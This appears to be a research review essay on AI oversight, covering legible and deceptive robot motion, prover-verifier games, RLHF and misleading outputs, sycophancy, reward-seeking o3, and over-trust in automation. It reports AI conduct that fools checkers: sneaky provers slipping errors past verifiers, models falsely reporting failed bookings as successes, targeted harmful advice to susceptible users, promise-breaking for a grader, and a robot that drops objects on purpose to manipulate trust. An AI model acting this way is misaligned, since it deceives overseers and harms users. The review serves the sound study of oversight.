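Here P is the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal after watching the motion so far, and f(t) gives more weight to early moments. The robot can't observe P directly, so it needs a model of the observer. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes a model in which the observer expects the robot to be efficient and guesses whichever goal the motion so far would reach most efficiently.

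Suppose the robot estimates her guess at four moments and weights them 4, 3, 2 and 1. (The probabilities are invented.)

| Path to the left cup | Her probability for the left cup at each moment | Legibility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.50, 0.55, 0.70, 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Swings out to the left first | 0.70, 0.85, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Starts towards the right cup | 0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.33 |

A robot picks the path with the highest score to help the observer understand it, or the lowest to mislead her. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa later studied this second kind of motion as deceptive. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* borrows one observer model from earlier work and uses it to plan both legible and illegible motion. The designer changes only what the robot tries to do with the model.

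*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that exaggerated motion can make the goal clearer but the motion less predictable. An observer who already knows the goal expects the straight path, and so may not want legible motion. Reports involve a similar trade-off, because a message that opens by reporting a departure from the plan is clearer than a routine one but also longer and more alarming.

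Legibility matters for oversight if it leads to better corrections. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which legible motion conveyed a robot's intent better and drew more informative feedback, but it describes the effect on feedback quality as largely unexplored. The robots in this research also use a very general observer model, which describes how people infer goals rather than how a particular person does.

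### Solutions that are easy to check and solutions that fool the checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, gave a language model a similar choice. They first trained a model in the ordinary way, rewarding it only for right answers to grade-school maths problems. It got more of them right, but its working grew long and eventually became unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They had the most trouble on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

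The remedy uses two models. A large "prover" writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier", in many runs with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, scores how likely each one is to be right. The prompt gives the prover one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it should write incorrect ones that do. Training proceeds in rounds:

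1. The researchers train the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, using problems with known answers.
2. They train the prover in both roles against this verifier.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round.

In the version that worked best, a solution that scores above the average for its batch earns

reward = (verifier's score − batch average) × (+1 if the answer suits the role, −1 if it doesn't)

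and every other solution earns −1. A wrong answer that scores 0.8 above average is therefore worth 0.8 to the sneaky prover and −0.8 to the helpful one.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover got more answers right, and the contractors checked its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, but it solved fewer problems than the model Kirchner and colleagues had trained only for correctness. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and the contractors caught fewer of them. The result for the sneaky prover deserves less weight because it comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

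One model played both roles, with the same experience of the verifier in each. The roles differed in which solutions earned a reward. The model learned what a small model could and couldn't check. To the researchers' surprise, this carried over to human contractors, although the model had never trained against people.

The verifier's size also mattered, since a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although poorly chosen settings could also explain the result. If they are right, knowing what mistakes a verifier makes helps a model that is trying to get errors past it.

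A software company could train agents to write checkable reports in the same way, but it would need examples where it already knows what the report should mention. Maths problems come with answers, whereas someone would have to plant faults in database migrations to create such examples.

### What approval teaches a model

If the people who rate a coding agent's work can't tell whether it is correct, their ratings may reward the agent for the same things as the sneaky role, even though nobody deliberately gave it that role. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second model that predicts their ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch.

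The researchers trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the programmers had ten minutes for each program. The table shows how much more often people approved the models' work after training, and how often they approved wrong outputs.

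| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from a public chatbot site | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The judges spent about as much time on the later outputs, or slightly more, so they weren't careless. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models improved and misled people far less.

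For a year, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was the standard evidence that human feedback teaches models to mislead. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported major bugs in the code, which they say made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the three settings, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claim. They call their counter-evidence "not comprehensive", and the other two settings remain untested. The original results therefore don't reliably show what ordinary RLHF does, but nobody has shown that it is harmless.

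Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at what people reward. They define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, so agreeing with someone who is right doesn't count. In three public collections of human ratings, they compared how far the preferred response and its alternative endorsed what the user had said. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third.

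The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. Where the user made a false moral or interpersonal claim, the results differed widely between collections. Agreement was favoured by 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on answers, but disfavoured by 2.3 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values. So whether human ratings push models towards flattery depends on who does the rating and what the researchers ask them to judge.

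Many developers also use AI judges, and a carelessly worded instruction can make these judges reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write scoring rules for 20 admirable-sounding values. The rule for supportiveness rewarded responses that validate the user's views, and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user is wrong about the facts. After training on such rules, a small model agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test messages, compared with 37.9% after training with a neutral judge and 36.9% after training on rules that favoured the opposite values. Although nobody had asked for sycophancy, for all 20 values the model trained to favour the value was more sycophantic than the one trained to favour its opposite. The researchers had picked these values because they looked likely to cause this problem, and 20 random values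 had mixed effects.

Flattery is only one result of a flawed reward. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that models exploiting such a reward become indifferent to truth, which also leads to empty rhetoric and unverified claims. A model can produce these without any insight into its readers.

### Learning which users to mislead

The models in Wen's study knew nothing about the person who would check their work, so they could only learn what tends to convince people in general. An agent that works for the same developer every day can learn what convinces her. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this second situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

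In one setting, the model tried to book something for a user and the tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool's output and gave bad ratings when they heard about the failure, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. The billing developer is in much the same position as those users, because she sees the agent's messages but not the database.

The most worrying result came from a therapy-like setting in which Williams and colleagues had only 2% of users reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The text introducing each user contained hints about what kind of person they were. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in those few users and gave everyone else suitable advice, even in a version that never described the susceptible users as gullible.

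Selective behaviour like this is hard to detect. If 2% of users receive harmful advice, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none of it. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the model's scores on those tests but didn't make it much safer. When the researchers used another AI model to remove bad conversations from the training data, harmful behaviour fell in some settings, but in the booking task the model replaced its false reports with something harder to spot.

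All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the susceptible ones to reward harm, so the study can't show how often real ratings would produce this behavior. It does show how a reward and information about individuals can together lead a model to target some users. Without information that distinguished the users, the model could not have singled out the susceptible 2%, and encouraging harm with everyone would have lost it the approval of the other 98%.

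Excessive agreement has since reached the public in a less selective form, through a model that flattered people in general. Jittham (2026) recounts in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* that OpenAI withdrew this version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it endorsed obviously incorrect claims.

### What a user profile adds

Many assistants now keep notes about their users between conversations, and these notes amount to an explicit model of the overseer. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect of such notes with real people. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot as they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave several models these conversations, or a short memory profile based on them, and asked for advice on personal disputes.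 An AI judge checked whether each reply pointed out anything the person had done wrong.

Profiles raised excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with replies without context. They made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or for Llama 4 Scout, which instead became more agreeable after whole conversations. Some models also became more agreeable after artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so part of the effect comes from a long context of any kind.

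Jain and colleagues also asked participants how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. With two models, the explanations drifted towards the participant's views only when the model could accurately infer them. An agent can't mirror beliefs it hasn't worked out, so here more accurate inferences about the person led to more one-sided answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages that invite agreement with a doubtful claim and sent them to 14 models, changing only what came before each message.

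| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with personal content, but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| A long technical conversation | −1.45 |

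Models responded differently to the right profile than to someone else's, which suggests that the information about the user matters, not merely the presence of a profile. However, the researchers wrote each message to suit a particular invented person, so the profile may have made the claim more believable as well as making the model more sycophantic. The effect might be smaller for ordinary requests.

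A stored history also creates a new kind of mistake. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, includes a category in which the model confirms a memory that doesn't exist. The developer might write, "As we agreed yesterday, old invoices can change," when she and the agent made no such agreement. An agent that goes along with this lets her misremember an approval. A written log of what she approved would show whether she had allowed the change.

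The profiles in these studies describe who someone is and what they think. Neither study tested whether a model becomes more sycophantic when it is told what someone has or hasn't seen, such as a note that the developer hasn't seen the invoice rewrite. Such notes seem less likely to have that effect, because they give the agent something to tell her instead of an opinion to match. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that designers may need to leave profiles out when a task calls for factual correction. A billing agent could work without the developer's profile and still keep the list of what she has seen.

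### How much personal knowledge adds to persuasion

An agent seeking the developer's approval for its deletion might do more than agree with her. It might argue for the deletion and choose its arguments to suit her. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much such tailoring adds to persuasion. In three experiments, 19 models tried to change the minds of 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after a conversation that averaged about nine minutes.

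The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They put the participant's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included such personal data, or used a second model with access to that data to pick the most persuasive reply. On average, personalisation moved people's opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than one point. Simply instructing the model to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and instructing it to rely on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

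So most of the persuasive power came from supplying a lot of relevant-sounding information, which works on most people. A developer who reads a long, well-argued deletion request therefore has reason to be careful even if the agent knows nothing about her. Current models are very good at this kind of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against people who included four world-champion debaters.

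Other results look less reassuring. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues as showing that personal data raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. But *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the same line of work as comparing human debaters with GPT-4 given demographic data. If the 81.2% comes from that comparison, it includes any advantage GPT-4 had over people without the data. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals matched to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals written for a different type of reader did worst in both. Because these effects are so inconsistent, the British experiments are the best guide to how personalization affects political opinions, given their size and design.

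These studies are a weaker guide to approvals, because the personal data in them covered people's opinions and backgrounds, not what they could check. An agent that knows the developer hasn't seen the invoices knows which omission she wouldn't notice, and this could matter far more than knowing her age or how she votes. Williams's booking task is closer to that case, because the false reports worked only where users couldn't see what had happened.

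### Obeying a correction and agreeing with it

Sycophancy can look like correctability because both involve doing what the overseer wants. They differ when she is wrong. A correctable agent stops when she tells it to, even if she has no good reason, but it doesn't have to accept her account of the facts. Here are three messages the developer might send.

| Message | The facts | Correctable and honest | Sycophantic |
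|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop, you've changed customers' totals." | It has | Stops, confirms it and restores them | Does the same |
| "Stop, you've changed customers' totals." | It hasn't | Stops and shows her that they are unchanged | Stops, apologises and "repairs" correct records |
| "The invoice dates don't matter, carry on." | They do | Explains why they matter and asks her to confirm | Agrees and carries on |

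When she is right, as in the first row, the two agents behave identically. A sycophantic agent will therefore get full marks for correctability on a test that uses only justified corrections. In the second row, the sycophantic agent damages the data because she complained.

Jittham's experiment contains both kinds of correction. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. The user then told each model that its answer was wrong and asked it to reconsider. Jittham calls this false pressure, but the user contradicted every answer, so the user was right whenever the model had been wrong.

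On average, models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 19.4% of trials and from a wrong answer to a right one in 6.1%. Without any pushback, 60.4% of their answers were right. If their first answers were about as accurate here, they gave in to roughly 32% of mistaken corrections and accepted only about 15% of justified ones, the opposite of what an overseer needs. Just asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, depending on the model. A developer who uses that question as a check can't tell whether the model changed its answer because it reconsidered the problem or because she seemed doubtful.

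There are reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Switches on that scale should have cut accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3 and doesn't explain the difference. The models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind current ones. People do only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so the models had little basis for confidence in their first answers. They also had no tools, whereas a billing agent can check its answer by adding up the totals again.

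How the overseer talks to the agent also matters. In the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models given no user profile agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the writers seemed open to it. The models had to detect that attitude to respond to it, and they responded in the least helpful way, because someone who is sure of a mistake most needs to hear about it. A developer can apply this finding by phrasing her doubts as questions and asking the agent to argue against her.

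### The overseer model or the reward?

In the shutdown example from the first section, the strength of the agent's motive for writing a vague report was how much vagueness would change the developer's decision multiplied by how much the agent would gain by continuing. The overseer model supplies the first quantity and the reward supplies the second. So for an agent that plans its reports, it makes little sense to blame only the model or only the reward, and it is more useful to ask how strongly each one affects behaviour.

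Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came close to varying the two separately. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, then gave each version false beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy was taught to believe that the automated grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another was taught the reverse.

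The documents always set the grader's preference against the developers' because a model told only what the grader preferred might have assumed that its developers wanted the same thing. Following the grader would then have been an attempt to serve the developers.

In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. It was then given a coding task that it could finish only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

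| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Further training made the model more willing to do whatever it thought the grader would reward, rather than simply less honest. It broke more promises if it believed that the grader wanted the task finished, and fewer if it believed that the grader wanted honesty. These beliefs had a modest effect on the early version's behavior but largely determined the late version's.

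A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more on average, though the trend was weak or unclear on some tests. The same tendency appeared in models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one of these models, gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in another, Kimi K2.5.

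The grader in these experiments is a program, so the supervisor who received the promise is closer to an overseer. The model knew exactly what the supervisor wanted, but broke the promise when it believed that the reward depended on someone else. An agent's understanding of its overseer's wishes gives her little protection if the agent has learned to please its grader. If the agent learns from her approvals, she is the grader, which brings back Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about the gap between what people approve and what they want.

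The evidence suggests that misleading behaviour usually requires both knowledge of the overseer and a reward for misleading, and that the reward matters more. In the maths experiment, the reward determined whether a model used the same experience of the checker to explain or to deceive. In Bhattacharjee's tests, adding a profile raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. The models got the same information, so the difference must come from how their developers built and trained them. Information about individuals still adds a risk, since it lets a badly trained agent choose whom to mislead. Withholding it is a sensible precaution, but developers who want honest reports should first address what they reward.

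Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer approves 90% of vague reports and 70% of plain ones, and that each approval earns the agent one point. Rewarding approval then teaches the agent to be vague. Now suppose that someone with full information later reviews one job in five, and the agent loses points for each important omission in its report. A vague report now earns an average of 0.9 points minus a fifth of the penalty, while a plain one earns 0.7, so plain reports earn more once the penalty exceeds one point. The reviews work only if the agent can't predict which jobs the reviewer will pick. If it can, it will learn to write plain reports for those jobs and vague ones for the rest, much as Williams's model behaved well with 98% of its users.

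## Do people over-trust an agent that seems to understand them?

If an independent reviewer checks one job in five, how closely the developer reads the other four depends partly on how much she trusts the agent. Trust is her belief about how well the agent will do, and reliance is what she does as a result, such as approving a deletion without reading it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) measure two ways reliance can go wrong when a person and an AI system initially disagree. Over-reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when the AI's is right.

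### Why checking falls away

A developer can check a more reliable agent less, but how much less depends on the action. Under the earlier rule for when a question is worth asking, the developer should spend two minutes checking a change like the invoice rewrite, where a mistake could take 600 minutes to repair, until the chance of a mistake falls below about 0.7%. For an edit where a mistake could take only 30 minutes to repair, the same check is worthwhile only if the chance is above 13%.

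Suppose she instead reads less of everything as the agent improves. The table assumes that she catches every mistake in the changes she reads. (The numbers are invented.)

| Month | Mistakes per 100 changes | Share of changes she reads | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 12 | 4 | 10% | 3.6 |

The agent makes less than half as many mistakes as it did at the start, but more than three times as many get through. The number that get through rises whenever the unread share of changes grows by a larger factor than the mistake rate shrinks. She also gets little warning, because the agent often looks perfect in the changes she does read. In month 12 she reads ten of every hundred, and about two times in three she finds nothing wrong.

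Psychologists call this kind of inattention complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that it occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. Their review also covers automation bias, in which people miss a problem because an aid doesn't flag it or make a mistake by following its bad advice. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias. The billing developer works under the conditions that produce complacency. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators may stop tracking an aid's performance and rely on their earlier judgement of it.

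People can also trust automation too little. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, they often underestimate imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect automation to be flawless and react strongly when it makes mistakes. Some distrust is justified, since an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time can leave people worse off than they would be without it. Experienced Claude Code users use automatic approval more, but we would need to know how often they miss mistakes to tell whether this is complacency.

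### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known experiment on over-trust in robots simulated a fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide volunteers to a conference room. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", and a hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, not to the marked doorway they had come in by.

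In the main experiment all 26 people followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. The researchers tried other kinds of failure with 16 more people. An experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down, and others saw it point towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World, in *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), that 37 of the 42 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. The five who didn't follow it must therefore have been among the 16.

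The groups are small, so even if all 13 people who had seen the robot fail followed it, the true rate could be as low as about 80%. People also had some reason to follow it, because the smoke was in the hallway they had entered by, and a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room may still be able to find an exit. Heading for a blocked, dark room is clearer evidence of over-trust, but very few people faced that choice.

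Simulations have produced different results. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of virtual mazes. Reported trust fell by 53% when the robot performed badly, and people who reported less trust were much less likely to use it again.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated an emergency in which the robot had already made mistakes and a crowd was running the other way. Only 12% of people followed the robot when it displayed no message, compared with 44% when it displayed a message claiming to know the closest exit. When the message asked people to follow "because I am a robot", 25% did, but the sample was too small to show that this empty reason had any effect.

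The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that the pressure of a realistic emergency made people treat the robot as an authority figure. That would explain why people responded differently in the mock fire than on screen, but it is still a guess. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) could name only one experiment from outside his own group that had tested a physical evacuation robot on people, and that robot influenced about 12% of evacuees. The mock fire result shows that people can ignore a robot's recent failures, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

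### Does apparent understanding increase reliance?

None of these robots seemed to understand the people they were guiding. An experiment testing whether apparent understanding makes over-trust worse would have to vary how well the agent seems to understand people, keep its accuracy the same, and count how often people accept wrong advice. Few experiments do this, and the closest ones each leave out part of this design.

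*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how much people relied on advice that was no better than chance. In the first experiment, 135 people briefly saw a series of images marked as showing enemies or civilians, and then had to remember how one had been marked. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. When it disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their answers, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

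People who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to give in to it, but someone can think a robot is intelligent without thinking that it understands them. In a second experiment that varied how humanlike the robot was, people trusted the most humanlike version only modestly more than the least humanlike one. Participants weren't told during the task whether an answer was right, so they couldn't discover that the advice was worthless. Those who gave in had been only about 49% confident beforehand, so it was reasonable for them to take a second opinion.

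Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, varied personalisation directly. They asked 407 people whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a flood-barrier project. Participants first decided based on the experts' assessment, then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued against the experts. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, but some explained them with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and some added warmth through praise and emojis.

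In every condition, most people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Neither personalisation nor warmth made a detectable difference to these decisions. The plain assistant changed people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either personalisation or warmth reduced this effect, but adding both brought it back to roughly the plain assistant's level. People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI relied on the assistant more, though they didn't report trusting it more.

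This is evidence against the idea that a personal touch greatly increases reliance, but the test was narrow. The experts and the assistant gave opinions on matters with no correct answer, so the experiment measured whether people would side with an AI against experts, not whether they would accept wrong advice. The personalisation was also shallow. An assistant can offer to explain flood barriers in terms of a user's nursing background after reading a form, but noticing what she has misunderstood would show much more understanding of her.

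*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) comes closer to apparent theory of mind because it changed what people believed about a model's mental capacities, but it reports only "nuanced effects" on reliance. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred sycophantic models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more. An agent that always agrees with the developer may well seem to understand her, but a preference or a trust rating doesn't show that she would miss more of its mistakes. The higher trust ratings after robot cross-training have the same limitation.

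Some extra trust in an agent that seems to understand people would be justified. If it correctly guesses that the developer wants no customer's bill to change, she has a reason to trust it about her goals. But that gives her very little reason to trust its conversion of invoice dates, and the danger is that she may take its grasp of her goals as evidence that the dates are right. Whether people make this mistake with agents that anticipate their needs is still an open question, but people can rely too much even on assistants that don't. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people answering medical questions with access to AI checked facts significantly less and did worse.

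### A robot that plans around trust

An agent can also model trust itself and act on it. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a robot that does both. They had introduced it in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, and the later paper adds the possibility that the robot fails. The robot and a person clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object herself. The team earns these points:

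| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot can't observe trust, so it keeps a probability for each level from 1 to 7 and updates these probabilities as it watches what she does. The model has two parts, which the researchers fitted to data from 222 people. The first describes how trust changes after each outcome:

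average next trust = α × present trust + β

The values of α and β depend on what has just happened, for example whether the robot moved a bottle or dropped the glass. Successes generally raised trust and failures lowered it. The second part predicts whether she will let the robot continue. Her trust determines b, her estimate of the chance that it will succeed with this object, and then

P(she lets it continue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure]))

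If b for the wine glass rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance that she lets the robot take it rises from 14% to 86%. For a bottle, the same change raises the chance only from 65% to 71%. The robot therefore gains most from her trust when it reaches for the glass, and it can earn that trust at little risk by moving bottles first.

The planning algorithm found this strategy by itself. Chen and colleagues compared the trust-aware robot with one that ignored changes in trust and went for the glass first. In an online experiment, 201 people watched videos of the robot, and the trust-aware version earned significantly more points. People stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. When 20 people worked with a real robot, they never stepped in for the can with the trust-aware version, and they stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

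Both robots always succeeded in these experiments, so every intervention was unnecessary and fewer interventions meant better teamwork. An overseer can't assume that an agent will always succeed. A billing agent that used the same strategy would send the developer several harmless requests before asking to delete the old table, and by then she might approve the deletion without reading the request. If the agent wrongly believed that the deletion was safe, using its trust model this way would have made her less likely to catch the mistake.

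Chen and colleagues also computed what the robot should do if it knew that it would drop the glass nine times in ten. It reached for the glass first, because the person was most likely to step in before she had learned to trust it. They then allowed the robot to fail on purpose and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3, so it lost less by dropping one. The best plan was to test her trust by starting with the can. If she let the robot take the can, it deliberately dropped the bottles so that she would stop it when it reached for the glass.

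In a simulation with no human participants, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust. The robot also couldn't speak, so the comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of telling the person that it usually drops wine glasses.

### Adapting to the trust that people report

Srinivasan and Thomason tested gentler methods on people. Members of the public answered 30 science questions each, and doctors made 30 diagnoses each from written symptoms. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, and chose a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated the AI, which was right 71% of the time in its well-calibrated version and 64% in an overconfident one.

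Doctors' trust in the AI affected how they used its advice. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The assistant then adapted to each person's latest rating, giving reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced misplaced reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Making people pause when their trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but pauses did not help people who trusted the AI too little. The results also held with a real language model.

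These are the best results so far for an agent that adapts to trust, and unlike Yazan's experiment they measure reliance on answers that were wrong. But each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 members of the public, and the setup was favourable. Participants learned the right answer after every problem, which a developer approving database changes rarely does, and the assistant depended on them to report their trust. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the interactions alone, none of their methods could accurately identify moments when it was high or low. An agent that estimates a developer's trust from how quickly she approves changes may therefore often be wrong.

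The argument for adapting to individuals is that they differ widely. In the data on one-way AI advice, Riedl and Weidmann found that differences in how readily people deferred to the AI were up to nearly as large as differences in their own judgement. A warning that suits one reviewer will be too weak for some and annoying to others. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers build deliberate friction into agents, and some forms of it, such as a pause before every deletion, don't require estimating anyone's trust.

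### May an agent manage its overseer's trust?

An agent that lowers excessive trust makes its overseer more likely to notice a problem. Robinette told R&D World that robots "need to be able to tell people when they should not be trusted". But an agent that estimates the developer's trust and acts to change it is managing her state of mind, and it could use the same estimate to make her less careful.

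Accuracy alone does not settle the dispute. The robot that drops bottles on purpose gives the person a more accurate view of the danger to the glass, but it does so with false evidence about how well it can hold a bottle. This is covert influence that bypasses her judgement, so it counts as manipulation even though it helps her. The plan depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who knew about the plan would no longer read a dropped bottle as clumsiness. At best she would take it as a strange warning about the glass, which the robot could give more clearly in words. A forced pause or a list of the agent's recent mistakes could still work even if she knew exactly why the agent was using it.

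To decide how much trust is too much, the agent also needs an estimate of its own reliability. Suppose the billing agent believes that it makes mistakes in 1% of changes when the true figure is 5%. If the developer reads half of its work, the agent may conclude that she trusts it too little and try to reassure her, which would discourage checks that she was right to make. A rule that lets an agent give reasons for more checking but never for less would prevent this, but it would also leave some unnecessary distrust uncorrected. An agent could also follow the rule and still use up her attention by filling a report with warnings about trivial changes before she reaches the invoices.

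Disclosure is the usual remedy for hidden influence, but it seems to do little to correct over-trust. Holbrook's robot told people that it was fallible and that the decisions were theirs, and they still reversed most of their answers when it disagreed. Every participant heard this warning, so the experiment can't show whether it had some smaller effect. Disclosure can even increase compliance with advice people distrust, according to a 2013 paper by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain cited in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). But telling the developer that the agent adjusts its reports to how much she trusts it has a different purpose, which is to let her object to that influence, allow for it or turn it off.

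Consent goes further, because she can choose the methods in advance. She might ask the agent to pause after 20 quick approvals, or to give the best argument against any deletion, much as she might ask a colleague to challenge her when she is rushing. Agreeing to let the agent keep her trust "at the right level" would be much riskier, because someone who already over-trusts it would readily agree, and so hand over the judgement that most needs checking. Her consent also can't cover others who are affected, such as the customers whose bills depend on her review and who have not agreed to anything that makes her less careful.

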